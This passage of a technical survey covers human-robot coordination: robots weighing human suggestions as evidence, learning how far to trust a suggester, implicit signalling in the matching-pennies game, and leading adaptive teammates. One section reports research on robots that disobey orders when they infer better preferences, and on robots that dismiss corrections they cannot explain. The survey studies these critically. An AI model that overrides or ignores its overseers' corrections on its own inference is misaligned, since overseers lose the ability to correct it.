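Robot A then combines B's belief with its own by multiplying the two probabilities of each state and rescaling. If several candidates remain, A uses the combined belief that the largest number of possible histories lead to. It then looks up the best joint action in a policy designed for a team that shares all its observations. In the experiments, one robot acted as coordinator and the others carried out its decision, so the other robots' suggestions served only as evidence.

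The table gives the average reward on five cooperative tasks. In Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before choosing which to open. In the others, robots meet on a grid, push boxes or visit sites on Mars. Asmar and Kochenderfer made every task except Tiger harder, because in several of the original tasks a single robot's observations were enough.

| Task | Robots share all observations | They send a plan label | They send only suggested actions | One robot's observations guide all | No communication |
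|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 2 agents | 59.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid, 3 agents | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Meeting on a grid of 27 cells | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box pushing with unreliable sensors | 204.3 | 203.2 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 138.5 |
| Mars rovers, 2 agents | 23.9 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

The team does better when it shares every observation than when it relies on one agent's. Suggested actions provide 96% of that gain in Tiger, but only 45% for the Mars rovers.

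The robot can make up the difference by sending a more specific label than its action. The planning program stores a policy as a list of vectors. Each vector gives the value of one plan in every state, and the robot follows the plan with the highest average value under its current belief. Several plans can begin with the same action, so "west" could be the start of "go west and search the corner" or of "go west and wait". If the robot sends the number of the vector instead of the action, its partner learns which plan it is following and can rule out more beliefs. With this label, the Mars rovers do as well as if they shared everything.

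The number of beliefs left on the list is a poor predictor of how many points are lost to an ambiguous action. The list for the Mars rovers never grew beyond two beliefs on average, but the ambiguity lowered their score by 4.1 points out of 23.9. In box pushing, the list grew to about 192 beliefs, and the robots lost only 3.4 points out of 203.2 compared with sending labels. Presumably the best action was similar under most of those 192 beliefs but differed between the rovers' two.

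A person could not send such labels, because sender and receiver need identical lists of vectors. Suggested actions are easier for people to send, but this method does not allow for error. It assumes that every message arrives intact and that each robot knows its partners' policies. Both assumptions held exactly in the experiments. If a person made one mistake, the robot could discard the person's true belief and be unable to restore it. Asmar and Kochenderfer do not determine how closely the assumed policy has to match the real one.

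### Learning how far to trust the suggester

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers chose τ and β beforehand. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the robot estimates β as it goes along. It assigns a probability to each combination of a world state and one of five values of β (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10), and one application of Bayes' rule updates its beliefs about both. Suppose the robot knows that its three possible actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. A suggester with β = 1 suggests them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, while a random suggester (β = 0) suggests each a third of the time. If the robot thought these two types equally likely and the suggester names the worst action, the probability that the suggestions are random rises from 50% to 79%. Usually the robot doesn't know the state for certain, so a surprising suggestion changes its beliefs about both the world and the suggester.

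The next table compares robots that received a suggestion at every step from noisy-rational suggesters of different quality.

| Robot | Tag, true β = 1 | Tag, true β = 5 | RockSample with eight rocks, true β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 |
| Obeys | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 |
| Updates, assuming β = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 |
| Updates, assuming β = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 |
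| Updates and learns β | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 |

Treating suggestions as evidence does not by itself protect a robot from bad advice. In RockSample, the robot that trusted a poor suggester too much scored 15.0, well below the 21.6 it would have scored alone. The robot that learned β did as well as one that knew β from the start.

A suggester's reliability can also change, for example when an operator gets tired. A robot that assumed a 5% chance of such a change at every step recovered quickly when the suggestions got worse, while one that assumed constant reliability took much longer. But under the same 5% assumption, a robot that gets no new suggestions loses most of what it has learned about the suggester within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial.

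Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the robot ask for suggestions. In Tag, asking uses up a turn during which the target can move. With a random suggester, a robot that assumed β = 5 asked 21.6 times per trial and scored −15.0, compared with −10.8 for a robot that never asked. The learning robot asked 0.33 times per trial and scored −11.3. With a very good suggester (β = 10), the learning robot asked 3 times and scored −7.1. It asked most when β was 1, at 5.3 times per trial, and scored slightly below the robot that never asked.

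In RockSample with four rocks, each request for a suggestion subtracted 1 from the robot's score, and the learning robot never asked, even when the suggester was excellent. With that suggester, a robot that assumed β = 5 scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for a robot without suggestions. The learning robot started out too unsure of the suggester to accept the penalty for a first request, so it never found out that the suggestions were worth it.

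An overseer could avoid this by testing the suggester beforehand. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which the researchers tell people what to aim for and ask them for feedback based on that aim. The robot is also given the aim, so it can choose the β that best explains their feedback. *HARPS* (2021), a system in which a robot can query a human operator, instead assumes that the operator's accuracy and availability are known in advance.

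Language models can learn to distrust advice in a similar way. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) gave a model six other models as advisers and let it estimate from past questions how reliable each adviser was and how well it would do alone. On a set of harder tasks, Qwen3-14B consulted the advisers on 90% of questions when their answers were left unaltered, and on 21% when all the answers were replaced with misleading ones. With the misleading answers, it got 68.6% of questions right, compared with 50.6% when it always consulted the advisers and 66.5% when it never did. This task is easier than Tag in one respect, because the model finds out afterwards which answers were correct. The robot in Tag has to judge a suggester without ever being told whether a suggestion was good.

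### When the person and the robot want different things

The method depends on the person and the robot having the same objective. If their objectives differ, the robot can misread even an honest suggestion. If someone suggests "west" to clear a corridor for cleaning, a robot whose only goal is to catch its target will conclude that the target is probably in the west. It will conclude the same if the person says "west" to mislead it. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe their method as robust to poor suggestions but not to bad actors. Learning β helps only up to a point, because the lowest value on the robot's list is 0, which describes a random suggester. The robot could learn to ignore someone who always points the wrong way, but it could not learn to do the opposite of what they suggest.

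Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to infer them from the person's orders, which it may refuse. They prove that, with a correct model of the person, a robot that acts optimally on what it infers does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and strictly better unless the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns the person's preferences, it disobeys more, until it follows only the optimal orders.

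The result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions per round, robots whose models left out features the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether it can find preferences that would make that order the best choice. A robot with an adequate model nearly always can, so if it often fails, it should keep obeying.

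### When the robot misjudges how people choose

The robot also assumes that the person chooses actions by the robot's own policy, apart from occasional errors. This was true by design in the 2022 simulations, where the suggester was a program that used the robot's policy. None of the three Asmar and Kochenderfer papers tested human suggesters. Their closest substitute was a rule-based program in Tag that suggested a direction only when the target was near certain walls and the robot was not. This program did not follow the noisy-rational model, but the learning robot still scored −7.4 to −7.5 with its suggestions, compared with −10.8 without them.

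People can depart from the model in more harmful ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which the robot assumed noisy rationality, but the person was short-sighted or biased in some other way. The robot's inferences about what the person valued became much worse. They improved greatly when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, a slightly wrong model of the person led to only slightly wrong conclusions, both in simulations and with demonstrations by real people. The two results are compatible, because mistaking a short-sighted person for a careless one is a large error.

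Some evidence from human trainers supports a simple model related to the scaled-rational model. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method called Advise, in which people judge the agent's actions and the agent assumes each judgement is correct with a fixed probability. Griffith and colleagues first tested it with simulated feedback in 2013, and Cederborg and colleagues confirmed in 2015 that it worked with human trainers.

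A robot that learns β can also mistake a gap in its own model for randomness in the person's behavior. Suppose a person keeps pushing a robot arm away from a laptop, but the robot's model doesn't include laptops. The pushes look random to the robot, so its estimate of β falls. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) therefore treats a low β as a sign that the robot's model may not fit the situation. The robot can then stop and ask, or dismiss the corrections and carry on with its task. This choice matters to an overseer because a robot that dismisses corrections it can't explain will ignore those about things missing from its model.

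### When a suggestion depends on more than the state

The original method assumes that a suggestion depends only on the current state of the world. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledged in 2024 that this assumption becomes less reliable when suggesters act on uncertain beliefs. People may also consider how the learner has behaved so far. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells. The dog behaved badly, tolerably or well in the first two rounds. In the third it always took the tolerable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. Their ratings of the first step of the third round averaged 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if tolerably and −10.8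 if well.

The participants judged actions rather than suggesting them, but a person who suggests actions might similarly offer a modest improvement to a clumsy robot and the best action to a skilled one. If the clumsy robot took the modest suggestion to be what the person thought best, it would draw the wrong conclusion about the world.

The same assumption makes the robot treat repeated suggestions as independent evidence. In the 3 × 3 example with τ = 0.8, each "west" suggestion multiplies the odds that the target is in the west cell by 16. Three presses before the robot moves would raise the probability of the west cell from 20% to 99.9%. That confidence is unjustified if all three presses come from the same misreading of the map.

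## Signalling through moves that also do the work

When a person and a robot carry a table together, each push by the person both moves the table and gives the robot information, and the most informative push may not be the best way to move the table. A person who sends suggestions through a panel of buttons doesn't have this problem, because pressing a button doesn't directly affect the task. Bridge players do have it. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) gives the example of an opening bid of one club, which may have little to do with clubs and only signal to the bidder's partner that the hand has no dominant suit. But a bid also commits the pair to a contract if nobody bids higher, so partners can't use bids as freely as words.

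### A game without a separate signal

*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) reduces this problem to a game between a "prophet" and a "follower". A computer generates a sequence of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the prophet knows the sequence in advance. In each round both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and they score a point only if both choices match the bit. They then see the bit and each other's choice. They can agree on a plan before the prophet learns the sequence, but after that they can communicate only through their moves.

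The prophet and the follower move at the same time, so they cannot win every round by having the follower copy the prophet's move. Instead, the prophet has to tell the follower about future bits. A prophet who always plays the correct bit reveals nothing about future bits, because the bits are independent. The follower then does no better than by always playing 1, and the pair wins half the rounds.

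In *Online Matching Coins*, Finch (2014) works through two better plans. In the simpler one, the players divide the game into blocks of two rounds. In the first round of each block, the prophet plays the second bit of the next block, and the follower then plays that bit in both rounds of that next block. They always win the second round of a block. They win the first only if the follower's guess and the prophet's signal both happen to match the current bit, which has a probability of 1/4. They average (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625 points per round.

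Blocks of three do better because the prophet can send many of the signals in rounds that the pair would have lost anyway. The follower plays the majority bit of the block in all three rounds. If the block contains both 0s and 1s, the follower is wrong exactly once, and the prophet uses that round to play the majority bit of the next block. If all three bits are the same, the prophet sends the signal in the third round. Here is an example in which the first round serves only to start the plan:

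| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prophet plays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follower plays | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal for the next block | 1 | | 1 | | | | 0 | | | 1 |
| Point | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

The prophet lost no points by signalling in rounds 3 and 7, because the follower guessed wrong in both. In round 10 the follower guessed right, so the prophet gave up a point to signal that the next block would consist mostly of 1s. The follower can tell which move was the signal because it sees the bits. The signal came in the round where the follower guessed wrong or, if its first two guesses were right, in the third round of the block.

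Three blocks in four contain both bits and yield 2 points. The others yield 2 or 3 points, depending on whether the signal happens to match the third bit, averaging 2.5. The average is (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 2.5)/3 = 17/24, or about 0.708 points per round.

Longer blocks don't help if the prophet still sends only the majority bit. With blocks of five, the average falls to about 0.68, because the majority bit fits a longer block less closely and the prophet doesn't use a second lost round. *Efficient coordination in the lab* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2019) found that the majority rule with blocks of three is the best block code for a game of 55 rounds. To do better in a longer game, the prophet has to put more information into each signal.

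### Why the pair cannot win more than 81% of rounds

The best possible average follows from how much the follower can learn in each round. Suppose that the pair wins a share *x* of the rounds. After each round, the follower sees two things, the bit and the prophet's move, which can combine in four ways. The pair wins in only one of them, when both equal the follower's own guess. The follower's uncertainty about what it will see is therefore at most

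H(*x*) + (1 − *x*) log₂ 3

H(*x*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. Here it measures the uncertainty about whether the round will be a win. In the remaining share of rounds, 1 − *x*, the three ways to lose add at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

However, the random sequence contains one bit of information per round, and the follower sees all of it by the end of the game. An average round must therefore bring the follower at least one bit of new information:

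H(*x*) + (1 − *x*) log₂ 3 ≥ 1

A pair that won 90% of its rounds would break this condition, because the left side would be only 0.63. The follower would have to predict almost everything it saw, but the prophet would not have had enough opportunities to tell it that much. At 80% the left side is 1.04, which just meets the condition. The two sides are equal at *x* ≈ 0.811, and Gossner and colleagues proved that players with good enough plans can get as close to this average as they like.

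At the optimum, the three ways of losing are equally common:

| Outcome | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 81.1% |
| Only the prophet is right | 6.3% |
| Only the follower is right | 6.3% |
| Both are wrong | 6.3% |

To be right in 87.4% of rounds, the follower needs about 0.45 bits of information per round. About 0.13 of these come from rounds in which the follower is wrong, where the prophet can play either bit because the pair loses anyway. The other 0.33 come from the prophet's deliberate mistakes in rounds that the pair could have won. The prophet makes one only about once in 16 rounds, but each conveys about 5 bits on average because its timing is part of the message. In blocks of three, by contrast, the rules fix the round in which the prophet signals, and the prophet chooses only which of two bits to play.

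Even with the best plan, the pair loses 19% of the rounds because the prophet has no separate signal. With one extra button, the prophet could announce the next bit while still playing the current one correctly, so the pair would win every round after the first.

### A condition for any task of this kind

Cuff and Zhao extended the result to other tasks. Let X be the state of the world in a given round, A the informed player's action and B the follower's action. The states are independent from round to round, the informed player knows them all in advance, and the follower sees only the informed player's past actions. Cuff and Zhao proved that the players can achieve a given pattern of behavior, meaning the frequency with which each combination of X, A and B occurs, if and only if

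H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

The informed player can convey information only to the extent that it has some freedom in what it does. The information that the follower's actions contain about the current state can't exceed how much the informed player's actions still vary once we know the state and what the follower does. If the task fully determines the informed player's action, that variation is zero and the follower's actions can't depend on the state at all.

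Using this freedom loses points in the matching game because only one of the prophet's two moves is right. In many tasks, though, several moves are equally good. Suppose the prophet may press each button with either hand and the follower can see which. The prophet can then play every bit correctly and use the choice of hand to signal the next one. This adds one bit per round to the left side, enough for the pair to win every round after the first. Similarly, a person carrying a table might use the choice between two equally good routes through a room to tell the robot something, but the robot would still need to know what each route meant.

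To show that the players can reach the limit, Cuff and Zhao divide the game into long blocks and give both players the same list of possible action sequences for the follower. During each block, the informed player looks ahead, finds a sequence on the list that suits the next block, and encodes its number in actions that also suit the current block. At the end of the block, the follower decodes the number and plays that sequence in the next block. At 0.45 bits per round, a list for blocks of 100 rounds in the matching game would contain tens of trillions of sequences, so the best average is a theoretical limit that people could hardly reach by this method. Two people can, however, learn the rule for blocks of three in a few minutes.

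The limit stays the same even if the follower sees only the prophet's moves, and never the bits or the score. This is surprising, because in blocks of three the follower needs the bits to find the signal. The players need a different code, but they can reach the same average in a long enough game. An agent could in principle learn what it needs from a partner's moves without being told how well the task is going.

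The informed player's foresight matters more. Cuff and Zhao also considered an informed player who learns each state only as it occurs. If the follower sees that player's moves a round late, its actions can't depend on the current state, because old moves contain no information about new, independent states. The result is less discouraging when the state persists, because a person who knows where a stationary target is can reveal its position through their moves, and the information will still be useful later.

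Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez, who devised the matching game, analysed a broader class of repeated games in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006). In these games, communication is limited or lowers the score. Wittur explains in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* (2018) that the informed player's signal had no direct effect on the score in earlier models. In the 2006 games, the informed player must weigh the value of sending information against the points lost by sending it. The constraint in these games means the same as Cuff and Zhao's condition that the follower can't use more information than it receives.

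Wittur extended the model to scores that depend on two consecutive rounds, which brings it closer to physical tasks, where a move changes what can happen next. In one version, the state of the world can also depend on the players' earlier moves. Every achievable pattern of behavior must still satisfy a similar constraint. Wittur proved the converse, that patterns satisfying the constraint are achievable, only for certain patterns and did not calculate the best scores.

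### What happened when students played the game

García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, in *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information*, had 180 students at the University of Valencia play the matching game in fixed pairs. Each pair played two games of 55 rounds, and each player earned a quarter of a euro for every round the pair won. Thirty pairs played without communicating first. The other 60 could chat online for three minutes before each game. The prophet received the sequence only after the chat, so the players could agree on a code but not share the bits in advance.

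Pairs without chat won an average of 26.2 rounds, and pairs with chat won 31.9. A pair that sends no signals can expect 27.5. In *Palabras y acciones como mecanismos de coordinación*, García-Gallego and Rodrigo-González later simulated several plans on 100,000 random sequences. The median score was 34 with blocks of two and 38 with blocks of three. The highest expected score for any plan is 0.811 × 55, or about 44.6. García-Gallego and colleagues give a maximum of 45.85, but that can't be right, because Cuff and Zhao's proof of the upper limit holds for games of any length. A lucky pair may still score above 44.6 in a single game.

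The gap between the two groups is weaker evidence for the value of chat than it appears, because the groups played different sequences. All the pairs in a session had the same sequence, so the experiment used only six, and some of these had unusually long runs of the same bit. A follower who ignores the prophet and repeats the previous bit does well on such a sequence. The last column of the table shows in how many rounds repeating the previous bit would be correct, calculated from the number of runs that García-Gallego and colleagues report.

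| Game | Average score of all pairs | Pairs counted as signalling | Their average | Average of the other pairs | Rounds in which the bit repeated the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, first game | 27.8 | – | – | – | 30 |
| No chat, second game | 24.6 | – | – | – | 25 |
| First chat session, first game | 29.0 | 11 of 30 | 34.3 | 25.9 | 29 |
| First chat session, second game | 35.2 | 21 of 30 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 30 |
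| Second chat session, first game | 31.2 | 6 of 30 | 37.3 | 29.6 | 34 |
| Second chat session, second game | 32.1 | 13 of 30 | 36.5 | 28.7 | 35 |

Repeating the previous bit would have won about 27.5 rounds on average in the games without chat and 32 in the games with chat, almost the same gap as the one between the groups. But most followers who received no signals chose at random or kept to a fixed pattern such as all 1s, so the sequences probably explain only part of the difference.

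Comparing pairs that played the same sequence is more informative. In the second game of the first chat session, the pairs counted as signalling won 38.3 rounds and the others won 28.1. A follower who repeated the previous bit would have won 30. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of signalling, because García-Gallego and colleagues counted two pairs that signalled but coordinated badly as non-signalling. In the second session, signalling pairs scored only two or three points more than a follower could have got by repeating the previous bit.

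### How the students made their codes

Many pairs did not use their first chat to agree on a code. One pair settled on "55 rounds of 1s" and wished each other luck. Before the second game, that pair's prophet suggested playing 1 by default and switching to 0 only when a long run of 0s was coming. The follower agreed: "when I see that you change, I will change too". This rule is easy to remember, and signalling with it often loses no extra rounds, because the follower is still playing 1 at the first 0 of a run and the pair would lose that round anyway. The prophet also has to ignore a single 0 between 1s, or the follower will switch for no reason.

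García-Gallego and colleagues classed only 2 of the 30 pairs in the first chat session as having agreed on a code based on deliberate mistakes. One prophet explained that after a mistake, "the numbers that will follow are my last action". A broader definition would also include another pair from that session that played blocks of two, since these also require the prophet to make mistakes on purpose.

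The two pairs averaged 42.5 points, close to the theoretical limit, but they had some luck. One pair planned to signal only in rounds 1, 20 and 38, with the follower playing the signalled majority bit until the next signal. On random sequences, that plan would win about 32 rounds on average.

García-Gallego and colleagues saw signs of communication in several pairs that played without chat. In each game, the highest average (31.6 in one and 27.6 in the other) belonged to five pairs in which the prophet made at least one mistake, possibly on purpose, and the follower seemed to look for meaning in the prophet's moves. The groups were small, and the mistakes may not have been signals. When García-Gallego and Rodrigo-González re-examined the moves, they classed only one of the 30 pairs without chat as communicating, compared with 42% of the games played after a chat.

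Players can sometimes work out a simple code during play. In the first chat session, four pairs planned to play the first game without signals but began to signal once the game was under way. Three of them settled on the rule of switching when a run was coming. The follower can discover this rule by copying the prophet and seeing that it works. A code that puts information into the timing of rare mistakes is much harder to discover, because the follower has to recognise that a mistake is deliberate and know which future bits it refers to.

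If a person deliberately made a poor move to convey something, a robot that treats their moves as noisily rational would take it for a slip. If the robot also estimates the person's reliability, it would trust their later moves less. Without an agreed code, one partner can still influence the other if it knows how the other usually responds to its moves, but it can't expect the other to decode a deliberate mistake.

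## Leading a teammate that adapts to what it sees

A partner who can't decode someone's moves may still react to them. If a person carrying a table with a robot keeps veering left, a robot that expects this to continue will shift left too, even though the two never agreed on what veering left means. A person who knows how the robot reacts can therefore choose moves that will produce the reactions they want.

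*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2010) turned this idea into a planning problem, and *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) extended it. In their example, an old rover on Mars can no longer be reprogrammed. It watches other robots and does whatever would be best if they carried on as before. A new rover arrives with better information about where to explore. The two can't communicate, but the new rover knows exactly how the old one chooses its actions.

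### The cheapest path to a better joint action

In every round of their main example, a leader and a teammate each choose one of three actions at the same time and receive a joint payoff.

| | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 | Teammate plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays 3 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The leader and its teammate have both been playing action 1, for 25 points a round, and could earn 40 if both played 3. The teammate always plays the best response to the leader's previous action, so it answers 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, one round later. It doesn't switch to 3 by itself, perhaps because it doesn't fully know the leader's payoffs or doesn't trust the leader to play 3 too.

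The leader can jump straight to 3 or pass through 2 on the way. The loss in each round is the difference from 40.

| Round | Jump: leader, teammate | Payoff | Loss | Gradual: leader, teammate | Payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 25 | 15 | 1, 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 0 | 40 | 2, 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 40 | 0 | 3, 2 | 33 | 7 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 40 | 0 | 3, 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | | 55 | | | 52 |

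The gradual path takes one round longer but loses 3 fewer points, because it avoids the worst mismatch. By the end of round 4, both paths have earned more than staying at 25 would have. If the teammate never adapted, the leader would do best to stay with action 1.

### Teammates with longer memories

A teammate may also respond to several past moves, on the assumption that the leader will keep choosing each action as often as it did in those rounds. This can change which path is cheaper:

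| Moves the teammate remembers | Total loss, jump | Total loss, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 52 |
| 2 | 55 | 89 |
| 3 | 95 | 96 |

With a memory of two, a single jump is still enough. The teammate then expects actions 1 and 3 equally often, and its own action 3 has the highest average payoff against that mixture. With a memory of three, the leader has to play 3 twice before the teammate follows. The gradual path now takes two rounds of action 2 and three of action 3 before the teammate switches to 3. (Stone and colleagues print 106 instead of 96 for this path because they count the first round as a loss of 25. The jump is cheaper either way.)

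A single correct response doesn't prove that the teammate has changed its habits. In another of their examples, a teammate that remembers the leader's last three moves chooses the best action, abandons it in the next round when an old move drops out of its memory, and returns to it once it remembers only the leader's new move.

Planning also gets harder as the teammate's memory grows. With a memory of one, the path that loses the least payoff reaches the best payoff in at most as many rounds as the player with fewer actions has actions, since a path that repeats an action includes an avoidable detour. A program can find this path in time proportional to the cube of the number of actions. With longer memories the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large cases. In 30 seconds, an ordinary laptop could solve games with 60 actions per player for a memory of one, but only 9 for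 a memory of three and 4 for a memory of five.

Detours are common in larger games. Among 1,000 random games with ten actions per player and a memory of one, 928 had at least one starting point from which an indirect path was better than jumping directly. No optimal path took more than five rounds, though, so the longest possible paths seem to require specially constructed games.

If the teammate makes some of its moves at random, the leader has to consider every payoff in a row of the table, since any of them may occur. In one example, when 40% of the teammate's moves are random, the leader should stop aiming for the highest payoff and choose a safer action. A teammate that acts entirely at random can't be led, so the leader picks the row with the highest average payoff.

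### Teaching by giving up reward

So far the leader has changed only what the teammate expects it to do. Stone and colleagues also consider a learner that doesn't know how good its own options are. They model this as a bandit problem, in which a teacher and a learner take turns playing slot machines, see each other's results and add up their winnings. Only the teacher knows the machines' average payouts, and it can use all three machines. The learner can use only the two worse ones, and it always picks the one that has paid more on average so far.

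Suppose the machines pay 10, 9 and 5 on average. The second and third have each been pulled once, paying 6 and 7, so the learner is about to choose the third. If the teacher uses the best machine, the two can expect 10 + 5 = 15 points in this round. If the teacher demonstrates the second machine instead, it gives up 1 point on average. A result above 8 would raise that machine's observed average above 7, and the learner would switch to it. If this happens more than half the time, the two can expect more than 9 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 16 points.

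With one round left, teaching pays if its cost is smaller than its expected benefit:

μ\* − μ₁ < Pr(the learner switches) × (μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ\*, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average payouts of the best, second-best and third-best machines. The teacher should never demonstrate the worst machine or the one the learner is about to choose anyway. It should also let the learner try any untested machine for itself.

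Teaching is usually more worthwhile when more rounds remain, because the learner has longer to use what it has learned, but there are exceptions. In one example, the machines give 1 point with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16. The second has given a point once in three pulls and the third twice in five. With one round left, a demonstration gives up 0.1 points for an expected benefit of 0.096, so the teacher shouldn't teach. It should teach with two rounds left, but not with three or four, and again with five to sixteen.

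One reason for such reversals is that the learner may soon discover its mistake without help. Suppose the second machine pays 2 on average but varies a lot, and the third almost always pays 1. Their first pulls happened to pay 3 and 3.4. The learner will choose the third machine and get about 1, which lowers that machine's average to 2.2. It will then switch by itself, so a demonstration with two rounds left would be a waste. With only one round left, the learner has no time to correct itself, so a demonstration that gives up little reward is worth trying even though it has less than a 4% chance of changing the learner's choice.

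Demonstrations are rarely the best move in this model. For one problem with 15 rounds, Stone and colleagues calculated the best action in 81,600 possible situations, and teaching was best in only 1,300 of them.

A demonstration can also keep the learner away from a disaster. Suppose the learner can choose among three machines. The first pays 10 or −9, the second 1 or −1, and the third 0 or −1,000,000, each with equal probability. The third has been pulled once and paid 0, so it looks harmless. The learner is about to choose the first, but if it loses 9, the third will look best. With two rounds left, the teacher should demonstrate the second machine now, to give the learner a better alternative in case the first one pays −9.

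### When two followers hold each other in place

A leader with a single best-response teammate can always reach the highest payoff, because once the leader plays its part of the best joint action, the teammate will eventually respond with its own part. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that a leader cannot always do this with two such teammates, each of which responds to the previous moves of both other players.

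| | Leader 1, C plays 1 | Leader 1, C plays 2 | Leader 2, C plays 1 | Leader 2, C plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| B plays 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

All three start with action 1. As long as C plays 1, B does better with 1 whatever the leader does, and the same is true of C as long as B plays 1. The team could earn 20 points, but only if B and C switched together, and neither has a reason to switch first. The leader's best option is to play 2, which earns 8 points per round. In other games, the best outcome the leader can reach is a repeating cycle of joint actions.

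Adding leaders doesn't always help. This team could reach 20 if B or C were a second leader, but a team of two leaders and two followers caught in the same trap could not. An overseer of several agents that react to one another could face the same problem, since changing the overseer's own behaviour may not give any single agent a reason to change what it does.

A longer memory can make the best payoff reachable or unreachable, depending on the game. In one game, followers that remember only the last round switch actions at the same time and keep failing to coordinate, like two people who step aside in the same direction in a corridor. When they respond to an average of the last two rounds instead, they settle on the best joint action. Agmon and Stone also give a game in which the longer memory makes the best payoff unreachable.

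### Watching a partner or asking a question

Sometimes the less-informed partner can ask instead of waiting to see what the other does. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) studies a robot that brings tools to a worker. The worker takes a shortest route to one of many workstations, and the robot must work out which one and fetch the right tool. The robot can ask whether the worker's station is in a given set, but neither moves while the worker answers.

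The loss from waiting depends on how long the worker's route stays ambiguous. Suppose two stations are both four columns to the right, one of them one row up and the other three rows down. A step to the right could lead to either. If the worker is equally likely to take any shortest route, it first steps up on the third move on average when heading for the upper station, and first steps down on the second move on average when heading for the lower one. Macke, Mirsky and Stone call this average the expected divergence point.

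A question is useful only if the answer would change what the robot does before the worker's route gives the goal away. If the tools for both stations are in the same toolbox, for example, the robot can start walking there without asking. The value of a question *q* is the amount by which its answer reduces the expected cost of finishing the task:

V(*q*) = E[cost] − Σ Pr(*r*) E[cost | *r*]

The sum runs over the possible answers *r*, and the robot asks only if V(*q*) exceeds the penalty for asking the question. In simulations with 50 workstations and five toolboxes, each question carried a penalty of half a step, plus an extra penalty for each station it named. Without the extra penalty, this method did about as well as simpler rules for choosing questions, but it did much better as the extra penalty rose. It also asked 23% fewer questions in total when the extra penalty reached half a step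 per station.

The robot assumes that the worker answers truthfully and never takes a wasted step. It rules out a station after one move that doesn't fit, so a single wrong turn by a real person could eliminate the true goal. The simulated worker also doesn't try to make its goal clear. A person heading for the upper station could move up first, which would reveal the goal at once without lengthening the route or requiring a code.

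### Tests with learned partners and people

Leading only works if the partner responds to what it sees, and some learned agents hardly do. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that teammates in ad hoc teamwork research usually follow simple rules or trained policies that no longer change. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents meant to adapt using a record of earlier play. In tests with six layouts and four kinds of rule-based teammate, they did not genuinely adapt even when given their teammate's exact actions.

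In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents that lead and follow in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, where two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking. The followers trained with partners that each stuck to one recipe, and they learned to wait. In 85.5% of episodes, they committed to a recipe only after their partner had. Another agent then trained with these followers and learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of episodes, and the follower adopted its recipe in 84% of those.

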